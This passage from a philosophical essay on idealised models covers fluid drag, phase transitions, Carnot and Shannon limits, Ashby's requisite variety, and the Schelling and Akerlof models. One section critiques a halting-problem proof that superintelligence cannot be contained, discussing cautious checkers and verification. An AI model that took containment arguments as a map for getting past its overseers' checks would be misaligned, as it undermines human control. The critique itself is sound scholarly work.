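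Nobody has proved that the drag stays above zero as the viscosity vanishes, but Quan and Eyink (2025), in *Weak-Strong Uniqueness and the d'Alembert Paradox*, cite substantial experimental evidence that it does. They also cite simulations of a disc that suddenly starts to move, in which the fluid begins in d'Alembert's flow but, at high Reynolds numbers, shows no obvious tendency to stay close to it. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, if the total friction along the stream vanished together with the viscosity, flows that began close to d'Alembert's would have to converge on it. They think the friction probably doesn't vanish. If they are right, friction on such a body differs from friction in Prandtl's formula for a flat plate, which does vanish with the viscosity.

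Quan and Eyink also argue that the equations for a fluid without viscosity may allow two flows from the same starting point, d'Alembert's smooth one and a rougher one that loses energy. *The Josephson-Anderson Relation and the Classical D'Alembert Paradox* (2021) describes the remaining puzzle as how the rougher flow produces drag. D'Alembert's idealisation may therefore fail as much because it assumes a smooth flow as because it leaves out viscosity.

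### Earman's principle and boiling water

In 2004 the philosopher John Earman proposed a rule that would have excluded d'Alembert's result of zero drag. Under this rule, as Luo and Chua quote it, an effect is not genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed". Zero drag disappears when viscosity is included, whereas the period calculated for a massless spring changes only slightly when the spring's mass is included.

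Earman's rule seems to imply that the boiling of water is not genuine. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from that of its molecules, starts from a sum called the partition function. The sum has one term, e^(−E/kT), for each state the molecules can be in, where E is the energy of the state, T the temperature and k a constant. With a finite number of molecules, the sum varies smoothly with temperature, and so does everything that physicists calculate from it. But the usual mathematical definition of a phase transition, such as boiling or melting, requires a sudden jump or kink in one of these calculated quantities. Only an infinite system can have one, and a kettle holds a finite number of molecules.

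*Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* (Wayne, 2010) sets out the philosopher Robert Batterman's argument that physicists cannot do without some infinite idealisations. Batterman calls an idealisation controllable if theory provides a way to compensate for it, as Rayleigh's correction does for the mass of a spring. Explanations of phase transitions use models with infinitely many molecules, in which the behaviour of molecules can be linked at any distance. Physicists cannot correct these models gradually, because the jump that represents the phase transition disappears with any finite number of molecules, however large. Yet they regard the infinite features as essential to the explanation.

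Near a critical point, where two phases become indistinguishable, many properties vary as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, and very different substances share the same few powers. Physicists derive this with renormalisation methods, in which they group neighbouring components into blocks, treat each block as a single component, and repeat the process to see which features of the original system still matter.

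Norton replies that the derivation needs only limit properties and no infinite system. To show that smooth functions can approach a jump, he imagines a series of particles, each with an energy that depends on its position x:

fₙ(x) = (x/L)²ⁿ

For every finite n, this is a smooth curve. When n = 1, the energy is 0.98 at x = 0.99L and 1.02 at x = 1.01L. When n = 1,000, it is about two billionths at the first position and over 400 million at the second. In practice this acts as a wall to the particle, although n is still finite. Similarly, a kettle of water changes so abruptly at its boiling point that nobody could distinguish the change from a true jump. Norton adds that if an experiment established a true jump, it would refute the theory that matter consists of atoms.

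He also argues that renormalisation cannot be applied to an infinite system. Each regrouping must leave the partition function unchanged, but in an infinite system this function is zero or infinite, so the requirement is meaningless. The infinite system is used only as a point that the results for finite systems approach.

Infinite systems can also behave in ways that no large finite system does. Norton's example is a chain of equal masses joined by springs. The force on each mass depends on the positions of its two neighbours, so one can choose a motion for two adjacent masses, calculate how the next must move to produce it, and continue along the chain. This can go on forever in an infinite chain, but it fails at the end of a finite one, where the last mass has no further neighbour to drive it. Norton finds a solution for the infinite chain in which every mass is at rest until the whole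 chain starts to move without any cause, violating conservation of energy. Physicists rule out such solutions by adding conditions, which they choose because they already know how finite chains behave.

According to Norton, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield sums up the same thought as "emergence before the limit", meaning that the new behaviour appears in systems that are large but finite. Butterfield also argues that behaviour can be new and robust and still follow from the theory of the parts, so phase transitions need not prevent us from explaining matter by its molecules.

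Luo and Chua think these replies, with others, have largely answered Batterman's worry. Norton's reply is convincing as an account of what happens in the kettle, and it rescues Earman's rule too. The extremely steep change is genuine, though the perfect jump is not, and the steep change is all anyone has ever observed. Wayne, writing before Norton's paper appeared, concluded instead that a model may explain something without representing it successfully. That could still be true if the infinite model helps people see why the details of a substance do not matter. But the model would then be indispensable to the people who use it, not to the boiling itself.

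### Relaxing the false assumption

These cases suggest a test. Let ε measure how far the real system departs from the false assumption, such as the spring's mass as a share of the load's, the fluid's viscosity, or one divided by the number of molecules. The test is to calculate or measure the result for several values of ε above zero and check whether, as ε shrinks, the result changes smoothly towards the one for the ideal system, where ε = 0.

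If the result approaches the ideal value as ε shrinks to zero, the ideal result holds approximately for every system with a small enough ε, although someone still has to find out how small that is. If the result settles on a different value, as the ellipsoid's ratio does, making ε smaller won't make the ideal result accurate. This test can't be done by looking only at the ideal system. D'Alembert's theorem is correct, so checking his proof would not have revealed the problem with real spheres.

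The answer can also depend on what someone wants to know. Wayne discusses a pendulum slowed by air resistance that grows with the square of its speed. In air half as dense, the pendulum takes twice as long to lose half its swing. Over any fixed period, the error from ignoring the air therefore shrinks smoothly to zero as the air gets thinner. Over an unlimited time it does not, because the swings eventually die away in any air, however thin, but would go on for ever in a vacuum. Wayne concludes that Galileo's pendulum, one of McMullin's model cases, is not a Galilean idealisation. It seems enough to say that the idealisation fails the test only over an unlimited time.

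## Theorems that hold for every machine of a kind

To fit Ashby's comparison with geometry, cybernetics needs theorems that hold for every system in a defined class, however far from ideal the system is, and physics already had an excellent theorem of this kind about engines.

### Carnot's ceiling

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives the rest to something cold. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot looked for the limit on how much work an engine can get from heat. His answer relies on a reversible engine, which wastes nothing. Running it backwards takes the same amount of work as it would have produced running forwards, and moves the same amounts of heat from cold to hot.

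The modern form of the argument starts with a reversible engine that turns 64 of every 100 joules of heat into work and passes 36 to the cold side. Run backwards, it uses 64 joules of work to draw 36 joules from the cold side and deliver 100 to the hot side. A rival engine that was 80% efficient would need only 80 joules of heat to produce 64 joules of work, and would pass 16 to the cold side. If the rival drove the reversible engine backwards, the pair would need no work from outside, yet in each cycle the hot side would gain 20 joules and the cold side would lose 20. Heat would move from cold to hot unaided, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So the rival cannot exist, whether it runs on steam, air or any other substance.

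The size of the ceiling follows from another version of the second law. A body at temperature T that gives up heat Q loses entropy Q/T, and one that receives heat gains it at the same rate. The total cannot fall, and in a reversible engine it stays the same. The heat passed to the cold side, as a share of the heat taken in, is therefore T_c/T_h, the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both measured from absolute zero. The highest possible efficiency is

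1 − T_c/T_h

Carnot's theorem limits the efficiency of any heat engine operating between 565°C (838 K) and 25°C (298 K) to 64%. An engineer can therefore reject a design that promises 70% between those temperatures without looking at the drawings.

The proof does not need a perfectly reversible engine. This matters because Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the idea of a reversible process internally contradictory, since its states must be in unchanging equilibrium although the process has to get from one to the next. Suppose the backwards engine is imperfect and needs 70 joules of work, instead of 64, to deliver 100 joules of heat. The 80% rival can supply that work from 87.5 joules of heat, so the hot side still gains 12.5 joules with no outside work. Ruling out a rival only slightly above the ceiling would take a better backwards engine,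 but never a perfect one. The argument needs only engines that come as close to reversible as anyone likes. In the terms Norton used for ellipsoids and kettles, it needs the limit property and not the limit system.

### Engines that have to deliver power

No engine that produces power reaches the Carnot limit on efficiency. In an engine that did, the working fluid would have to be as hot as the furnace while absorbing heat from it. Heat would then flow infinitely slowly, so the engine would produce no power.

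Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn, two physicists in Vancouver, asked how efficient an engine is when it delivers as much power as it can. In *Maximum Power Efficiency* (2025), Ahlborn recalls that the work began with his casual remark that Carnot's efficiency is "just an energy budget", and that two journals rejected the resulting note. It later appeared as *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975).

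Their model keeps the engine reversible inside but makes heat flow in and out at a limited rate, proportional to the difference in temperature. A simple version has heat passing equally easily at both ends, at a rate of K per degree. If the engine has efficiency η, its power is

½Kη(T_h − T_c/(1 − η))

The power is zero when η is zero, because the engine does no work, and zero again at Carnot's ceiling, because no heat flows. It peaks in between, at an efficiency of

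1 − √(T_c/T_h)

Between 565°C and 25°C, this gives an efficiency of 40%. At that efficiency, the fluid takes in heat at about 396°C and gives it up at about 126°C, so the engine loses much of the temperature difference in moving heat into and out of the fluid.

West Thurrock, a coal-fired power station in England, worked between the same two temperatures with an efficiency of 36%. This is close to 40%, but 40% is not an upper limit. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) lists 13 power plants with their temperatures and observed efficiencies. The table shows five of them, with Curzon and Ahlborn's value calculated from the temperatures.

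| Plant | Carnot's ceiling | Curzon and Ahlborn's value | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Thurrock (coal, UK) | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| Heysham (nuclear, UK) | 60% | 37% | 40% |
| Sizewell B (nuclear, UK) | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Doel 4 (nuclear, Belgium) | 50% | 29% | 35% |
| Calder Hall (nuclear, UK) | 49% | 29% | 19% |

Six of the 13 plants exceed Curzon and Ahlborn's value for efficiency, and none exceeds Carnot's. The square-root formula gives the efficiency of one model at maximum power, and an engine may differ from the model or run below full power to save fuel. Izumida (2026), in *Beyond low-dissipation regime*, works out how much of the formula applies to other engines. It is well established across many models that efficiency at maximum power is half Carnot's value when the temperature difference is small. The next term in the formula depends on how heat flows and how the losses divide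 between the hot and cold sides.

Esposito and his colleagues found a range of efficiencies that applies to more engines. They assume that the waste in each stage of the cycle is inversely proportional to the stage's duration. If Carnot's ceiling is C, the efficiency at maximum power then lies between C/2 and C/(2 − C), which is 32% to 48% for West Thurrock. Doel 4 is above its range, which ends at 33%. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only engines running at maximum power. Esposito and his colleagues suggest that plants outside the range may not be running that way.

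### Shannon's limit on noisy channels

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, proved a comparable limit for communication in 1948. If a channel carries one bit (a 0 or a 1) at a time and flips 11% of the bits at random, each independently of the rest, the sender could transmit every bit three times and let the receiver go with the majority. This reduces the error rate to 3.4% but takes three uses of the channel for each bit of the message. Sending every bit five times reduces it to 1.1% but takes five uses. With this method, the sender can keep reducing errors only by sending the message ever more slowly.

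Shannon showed otherwise. If the channel flips a share p of the bits, its capacity in bits per use is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.11, the channel's capacity is almost exactly half a bit per use. A suitable code with long enough blocks can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so at a higher rate.

The half comes from a counting argument. In a long block of n bits, the noise nearly always flips about 11% of them, and there are roughly 2^(n/2) ways to choose which. Each codeword (a block the sender is allowed to transmit) can therefore arrive as any of about 2^(n/2) different blocks. The receiver can tell the codewords apart only if their likely results hardly overlap, and there are only 2^n blocks in total, so there is room for about 2^n/2^(n/2), or 2^(n/2), codewords. Choosing one of them conveys n/2 bits in n uses of the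 channel.

Shannon proved that senders can get close to this limit without constructing a good code. He considered codewords picked at random and showed that, if there are slightly fewer of them than the limit allows, the average code makes very few errors, so at least one code must do as well. But nobody could use a typical code of this kind. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.4, a receiver that compared each incoming block with every codeword would have to make 2⁴⁰⁰ comparisons, a number with 121 digits. Codes with decoders that people could build came near the limit only in 1993, when Claude Berrou and his colleagues introduced turbo codes.

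The theorem therefore sets a limit on every code, including those nobody has invented, and guarantees that good codes exist. The guarantee is little help to someone who cannot find such a code or cannot decode it in time. Ashby does not address this difficulty when he applies the theorem to the brain. He reasons that the cortex has plenty of capacity because it can always use more nerve fibres, and concludes that the problem of how it protects its messages from corruption "hardly arises". But spare capacity helps only if the brain also has a suitable code, and engineers who had the same theorem worked for 45 years on finding codes they could use.

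Even the prohibition on codes that exceed half a bit per use assumes that the flips are independent. A scratch on a disc damages many neighbouring bits and leaves long stretches untouched. This noise is more predictable than independent flips, so a disc with 11% of its bits wrong can have a capacity above half a bit per use. A code that beat the half-bit limit on such a disc would show that someone had wrongly treated its flips as independent. The result would be consistent with Shannon's more general theory, which covers such channels too.

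### Requisite variety and its missing condition

Ashby's own theorem about a whole class of machines is the law of requisite variety, which he introduces as a game. A disturbance determines the row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The law's one condition is that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always made the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

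Suppose a table has a row for each of 12 possible disturbances and a column for each of 3 possible responses. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so a regulator can produce it for at most 3 of the 12 disturbances. Any regulator must therefore allow at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses.

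For example, suppose the weather leaves a room anywhere from 1 to 12 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, and a cooler can lower the temperature by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. At any fixed setting, the 12 kinds of weather give 12 different temperatures, so the condition holds. At best, the cooler can leave the room 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm, which is four outcomes. A weaker cooler that can lower the temperature by only 0, 1 or 2 degrees can also keep to four outcomes, by always leaving the room 1, 4, 7 or 10 degrees too warm. Both coolers reach the limit, but the law limits only the number of outcomes, so a cooler can reach it and still leave the room 10 degrees too warm.

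Ashby writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a fact about how a table can be arranged, like the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. This is true of the theorem, but only observation can show whether a real regulator's table meets the condition. Ashby recognises this when he says that experiments supply the tables.

Many tables do not meet the condition that no outcome appears twice in a column. Ashby mentions the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. The tortoise need not vary its response, because a single column of its table contains the same outcome many times. For such cases, Ashby gives a weaker version of the law. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number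 of responses. With 12 disturbances, 3 responses and k = 4, the minimum is one, so the law does not rule out perfect regulation.

People often leave out the condition when they repeat the law. According to the Cybernetics Society, the usual wording is "Variety absorbs Variety", and Ashby's own version, "only variety can destroy variety", also omits it. Ashby applied the law to politics as well, concluding that Hitler, who many people said had total control over Germany, could have had only "1 man-power" as a regulator. This conclusion requires the same condition, which dictators can often avoid. A curfew, for example, empties the streets whatever each resident had planned for the evening, so a single response produces the same outcome for an enormous number of disturbances. Ashby added that his claim would have to be tested in the future, and that its chief virtue for the moment was to be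 "exact and uncompromising".

### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a theorem about a whole class of machines to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

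The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, with a given input, will ever stop. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a checker that always got it right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, it runs for ever, and vice versa, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

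Alfonseca and his colleagues use the halting problem to show that harm cannot always be predicted. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone, and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who could always predict harm could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

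The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, which is much less than the paper's title suggests. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explained, two years before the containment paper, that any procedure for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many inputs but can still answer correctly for others. For example, we can tell without a general procedure that a program which prints the date and stops will harm no one.

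The definition of containment also matters. Alfonseca and his colleagues require a control strategy that stops a program if it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would let no harmful program through, but it fails their definition because it would also block some harmless ones. Most people would still say that it contains the programs it blocks. The more serious worry is that it might block every program worth running, and the theorem does not settle whether it would.

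They accept that formal verification, which proves that software meets its specification, works for some restricted classes of program, and they mention its use in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence could not belong to such a class, because it would take in the state of the world and would have to be able to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The ability to run any program does not make all of a machine's behaviour unpredictable, though. Suppose a program runs whatever it receives in a sealed workspace and then prints the word "done". Nobody can always predict whether it will print the word, but it will clearly never print anything else. Designers also choose which program to write, and they can choose one together with its proof. It is unknown whether they could do this for a superintelligence, and the halting problem does not settle the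 question.

The paper's own illustration supports the critics. A busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping, among very simple machines of a given size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and his colleagues wrote, the five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to determine the behaviour of about 40 machines of that size. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled them all and confirmed the record holder with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved the five-state case by studying the machines in it. The success may not extend far, since the six-state record holder in the paper ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

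Strictly speaking, no physical computer belongs to Turing's class, because his machines have unlimited tape. A computer with a fixed memory and no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, an observer could wait to see which happens. In practice, the wait could be far too long, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The finite memory of real computers is therefore a bad reason for an AI developer to dismiss the theorem.

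Alfonseca and his colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their title. They point out that people use phones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, and that people are confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They doubt that this confidence extends to a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot be used to determine whether it does.

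### Membership and tightness

Anyone who wants to apply a class-wide theorem to a real system should ask whether the system belongs to the class and whether the bound is tight enough to matter. The scratched disc and the curfew don't belong to the class. The containment theorem gives a weak bound, because it rules out only a perfect checker. It allows for a checker that fails once in a billion programs as well as one that fails on every program anybody would want to run.

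A theorem that covers more machines often constrains them less tightly. Carnot's ceiling covers every heat engine, but at West Thurrock it was 28 percentage points above the efficiency the plant achieved. The range for engines at maximum power is much narrower, and Doel 4 falls outside it. A loose bound can still be useful, since engineers can correctly infer from Carnot's ceiling that hotter steam allows higher efficiency. But a theorem about all possible machines must hold for the most ordinary and the strangest of them, so it may reveal little about the few that anyone will build. The same difficulty applies to theorems about power-seeking, which cover agents with a vast range of possible goals.

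## Models of systems with no real counterpart

A massless spring is close to a real one, Carnot's theorem covers every real engine, and Amphioxus is related to animals with backbones. Scientists also study imaginary systems that have none of these connections with anything real. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave an early defence of this practice in the preface to *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). He remarks that no practical biologist would work out the consequences for organisms of having three or more sexes, then asks how else a biologist could understand why there are always two. He quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who thought that contemplating "a wider domain than the actual" helps scientists to understand the actual. Fisher adds that this is almost a truism to a mathematician.

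The preface doesn't take the three-sex case further, but a rough version is easy to work out. The answer depends on what a third sex would do. Suppose every child needed one parent of each sex, and all sexes were equally common. With two sexes, two individuals who meet at random can breed half the time. With three, three individuals who meet at random include one of each sex only two times in nine. A third sex of this kind would make breeding harder, so its absence is not very surprising.

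Now suppose that any two individuals of different sexes could breed. With three sexes, a random pair could breed two-thirds of the time, and with ten sexes 90% of the time. The first members of a third sex could breed with everyone around them, while everyone else could breed with only about half the population. The new sex should therefore spread, and it becomes a puzzle that animals have only two. (Some fungi and single-celled ciliates do have many sexes, so Fisher's "always" holds only for the more familiar animals and plants.)

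Ashby's example of a rabbit's ovum that might have become a fish only raised a question, while Fisher's contrast also narrows down the answer. If a third sex would be one more parent to find, the difficulty of finding it may be enough to explain its absence. If it would instead be one more kind of possible partner, biologists have to look for a disadvantage that outweighs the extra choice. The calculation cannot show what that disadvantage is, or whether it exists.

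### Simplified, possible and purely mathematical systems

The philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones uses "missing system" for something that scientists describe as if it were a concrete object, although they know that nothing fits the description. In *Models and Fictions in Science*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) observes that scientists usually treat such a system as something that would be physical if it existed. They compare an imaginary population with a real one the way readers compare Orwell's *Animal Farm* with Soviet Russia.

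Some systems that don't exist are simplified versions of real things. The massless spring, for example, is a model of the real spring in a watch. A model of how a three-sex animal would live has a non-actual target, which is a possible system of which no example exists. Other models have no target at all. In a cellular automaton, for example, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a fixed rule, and a mathematician can study the resulting patterns without claiming that anything in the world follows the rule. Similarly, Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, discusses models that economists use to investigate how concepts are formally related, without drawing conclusions about any real economy.

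Philosophers disagree about how many models have targets that don't actually exist. Michael Weisberg wrote in 2013 that the targets of hypothetical models are strictly "nothing at all" or, more carefully, possibilities. In *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, Verreault-Julien (2022) replies that most of the standard examples have actual targets. He distinguishes what a model describes from what people use it to reason about. Orwell, for example, used talking pigs in *Animal Farm* to write about Soviet communism.

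One of Verreault-Julien's cases is the Hawk–Dove model, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species so seldom use their most dangerous weapons on each other. In the model, a "hawk" always fights over food and a "dove" always backs down from a fight. If the food is worth 2 units and a serious injury loses an animal 10, two hawks average −4 each, a hawk that meets a dove gains 2 while the dove gets nothing, and two doves average 1 each. When a fifth of the animals are hawks, both types average 0.8, so neither can increase its share. Most animals avoid fighting although each benefits only itself, whereas the usual explanation had been that restraint benefits the species. No real species consists of such hawks and doves, but Verreault-Julien points out that Maynard Smith and Price used them to reason about restraint in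 real animals.

His reading also suits Fisher, who imagined three sexes in order to understand two. It is less suitable when someone wants to know about the imaginary thing itself, as an engineer does when calculating whether an unbuilt bridge will stand. In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden (2000) explains that such a calculation can work because the engineer already has a theory that covers structures of that kind, and only has to work out what it implies for the new one. Fisher's imaginary biologist has no tested theory of three-sex animals, and would have to hope that what biologists know about two sexes also applies to three.

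### How segregation could happen and how it did

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, devised a model of segregated neighbourhoods that has become a standard example in this debate. Anyone can run it with dimes and pennies on a board of 64 squares. The coins start on random squares, with some squares left empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonally adjacent ones. A coin counts as content if at least, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own type. Each discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and the moves continue until every coin is content.

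A thoroughly mixed board can satisfy every coin. If dimes and pennies alternate like the colours of a chessboard, a coin in the middle matches four of its eight neighbours, one at the edge matches two of five, and one in a corner matches one of three. But people who start from a random arrangement nearly always end up with large blocks of dimes and large blocks of pennies. Sugden confirmed Schelling's result with a computer program.

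Suppose a penny has six neighbours, two of which are pennies, the fewest that will keep it content. If one of those two leaves, the first penny matches only one of its five remaining neighbours and has to move as well. It may settle next to a dime that had two dimes among its six neighbours. That dime now has two among seven, or 29%, and becomes discontented too. No coin moves because it has too many neighbours of its own type, so the rules contain nothing to counteract the sorting.

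Schelling's model shows how sharp segregation could arise among people who would be happy in a mixed area. He wrote in 1978 that "we can at least persuade ourselves that certain mechanisms could work". Showing that a mechanism could work is enough to refute the claim that a sharply divided city must have either residents who want sharp division or authorities who impose it.

To show that Schelling's mechanism segregated a particular city, a historian would need evidence that residents had mild preferences of this kind and moved because of them. The historian would also have to compare the effect with that of other causes, such as landlords and lenders who turned black families away. A map of the city would not be enough, because strong prejudice, official policy and Schelling's mechanism can all produce the same pattern.

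Sugden thinks Schelling nevertheless wanted to show more than a bare possibility. Before introducing the coins, Schelling describes how players at a baseball training camp choose their tables in the cafeteria. They accept mixed tables, but a player may hesitate to be the seventh at a table with six players of the other colour. This detail would be irrelevant if Schelling wanted only a counterexample, but it makes sense if he wanted readers to believe that real people have such preferences. Sugden later regretted calling Schelling's strategy clearly realist, and accepted that many modellers see their work as exploring concepts.

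### Credible worlds

Schelling made up a world and its rules rather than simplifying a real city down to a chessboard. Gelfert (2019) observes in *Probing Possibilities* that modellers in physics, biology and economics do the same. Sugden concludes that we cannot deduce anything about a real city from the chessboard, because everything Schelling deduced depends on the made-up rules. The inference has to be inductive, like an inference from some real cities to others. For example, someone who finds segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland too. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the chessboard's.

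He answers that an imaginary city can support such an induction if it is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how the world works. He compares such a city to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as people like them would. A credible model's assumptions must fit together and be consistent with what is known about causes. The preferences Schelling assumes meet the second requirement because psychologists and sociologists have found that many people have them.

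The comparison with Baltimore hides the fact that Schelling's chessboard contains only the causes he put there. Whatever divided Baltimore was a real cause, even if nobody has identified it, and it may also be at work in Cleveland. Finding the same pattern on the chessboard and in a real city is therefore weaker evidence of a shared cause than finding it in two real cities.

Tan (2022), in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, doubts that credibility is a reliable guide even to what is possible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling. Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* is a coherent story about people who foresee crimes, but such foresight may well be impossible. Tan adds that scientists normally judge a model by comparing it with its target, which they cannot do if the target does not exist. Judging credibility means inspecting the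 model alone. Sugden's second requirement partly answers this, since known causes do not include foresight. But then the evidence about causes supports the conclusion, and the feeling that the story could be true adds little.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that people can learn from a model that resembles nothing in the world, if it gives them good reason to doubt that something they had thought impossible really is. Roberto Fumagalli rejects this view in "No Learning from Minimal Models" (2015), arguing that its defenders have not explained which features of such a model could justify a change of mind about the real world.

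Who is right depends on what people had thought impossible. If they thought sharp segregation was logically impossible without strong preferences, Schelling's coins are a counterexample, however little they resemble people. If they thought it never happens in real cities without such preferences, they can reply that coins are not people. Schelling would then need evidence that people resemble his coins in the respects that matter, as Fumagalli's complaint implies. Schelling was challenging the first kind of belief, the kind that people introduce with "It stands to reason that".

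According to *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025), philosophers of science long assumed that models represent actual systems, and have only recently begun to ask how models can support claims about possibilities. It also reports that Norton, the critic of infinite idealisations, accepts talk of possibilities only where the evidence allows them.

### Minimal models

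In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) make a bolder claim than Grüne-Yanoff's. They argue that a model can explain what real systems do even if its explanatory power doesn't come from any features it shares with them.

One of Batterman and Rice's examples is the lattice gas, an imaginary fluid whose particles hop between the points of a triangular grid. All the particles move at the same speed, in one of six directions, and collide according to simple rules that preserve their number and total momentum. No real fluid is like this, yet over large regions the average motion of the particles closely follows the equations for the flow of water. Batterman and Rice explain this by placing water and the lattice gas in the same universality class, a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differing in detail. Renormalisation and similar methods can show which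 details make no difference.

Their other example is Fisher's explanation of why most species produce about as many sons as daughters. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, who together produce 160 young. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average eight young each and the females two. Parents who have sons will therefore have four times as many grandchildren per child as parents who have daughters. Any inherited tendency to have sons will spread until males are no longer scarce, and the same reasoning works in reverse if females are scarce. Hamilton (1967) notes in *Extraordinary sex ratios* that the argument does not depend on how sex is determined. It applies to mammals, in which chromosomes determine sex, and to turtles, in which nest temperature often does.

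In a 2015 reply, the philosopher Marc Lange raises two main difficulties. If water and the lattice gas explain each other's behaviour by belonging to the same class, water should explain the lattice gas as well as the lattice gas explains water, but nobody thinks it does. He also suspects that the account relies on shared features after all. Both fluids conserve momentum, for instance, which is part of why they flow alike.

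Lange's second point seems correct, but it doesn't make the demonstration that other details are irrelevant any less useful. That demonstration lets physicists apply Ashby's argument from membership to water, and Schelling offers no similar demonstration for cities.

### Extra assumptions and robustness checks

Nancy Cartwright objects that the results of economic models often come from assumptions that economists add to make the deduction work. Galileo imagined away friction and air to remove interference, so that one cause could act alone. Economists have few principles as powerful as those of physics, and hardly anything follows from "people do the best they can for themselves". So they also specify how many kinds of trader there are, what the goods are like and what everyone knows. These details do not remove interference, and the result may depend on them.

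George Akerlof's model of the used-car market (1970), which Sugden discusses alongside Schelling's, is a good test of the charge. Sellers know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its seller, so every sale could benefit both. Sellers value their cars at amounts spread evenly from zero upwards. At a price of $4,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. These cars are worth $2,000 on average to their sellers and $3,000 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $4,000. The same happens at every price, so no car sells.

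The result depends on the spread starting "from zero". Suppose instead that the worst car is worth a to its seller. At a price p, the average car on sale is worth (a + p)/2 to its seller and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so buyers will pay any price up to 3a. The table shows the consequences when the best car is worth $10,000 to its seller.

| Value of the worst car to its seller | Cars that sell | Share of all cars |
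|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | 0% |
| $1,000 | Those worth up to $3,000 | 22% |
| $2,000 | Those worth up to $6,000 | 50% |
| $4,000 | All | 100% |

If neither side knew the quality of individual cars, all the cars would sell in every row. Sugden suggests that the general lesson Akerlof had in mind is roughly that in all markets, other things being equal, trade falls as one side's advantage in information grows. The last row is a counterexample, but it remains true that sellers' private knowledge can keep the better cars off the market when the worst cars are bad enough.

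The calculation behind the table is a robustness check, which changes a model's assumptions one after another to see whether the result still holds. Such checks are the main reply to Cartwright, because a result that persists when the extra assumptions change probably does not come from them. Sugden is confident, for example, that Schelling's coins would still segregate on a board of triangles or hexagons.

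He is also confident, mistakenly, that they would segregate however weak their preferences, as long as they were not completely indifferent. Suppose each coin moves only if it has no neighbour of its own type. On a randomly mixed board with equal numbers of dimes and pennies, a coin with six neighbours has only a 1 in 64 chance of matching none of them. When such a coin leaves, no coin loses a matching neighbour, because it had none, and its arrival elsewhere doesn't take one away from any coin there. So a few coins move once, no others follow, and the board stays about as mixed as it was. Schelling's mechanism works with mild preferences, but they have to be stronger than this.

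Comparing models tests only the assumptions that differ between them. Any coin can move to any empty space at no cost, whether the board is made of squares, triangles or hexagons, so comparing the boards cannot tell us what would happen in a city where many people cannot afford to move or where landlords refuse them. A modeller could vary that assumption too, but each new set of models will share other false assumptions.

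Fisher's argument about sons and daughters holds however sex is determined, but it assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered what happens when they don't. In some parasitic wasps, brothers and sisters mate with each other before the females fly off to lay eggs. A lone mother with 20 eggs who produces ten sons and ten daughters sends out ten egg-laying females. If one son can fertilise all his sisters, she could send out 19. Selection then favours mostly female broods, which entomologists do find in these wasps. Nobody could have discovered this exception by varying how sex is determined, because every version of the argument made the same assumption about mating.

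## Ideal agents with unlimited computing power

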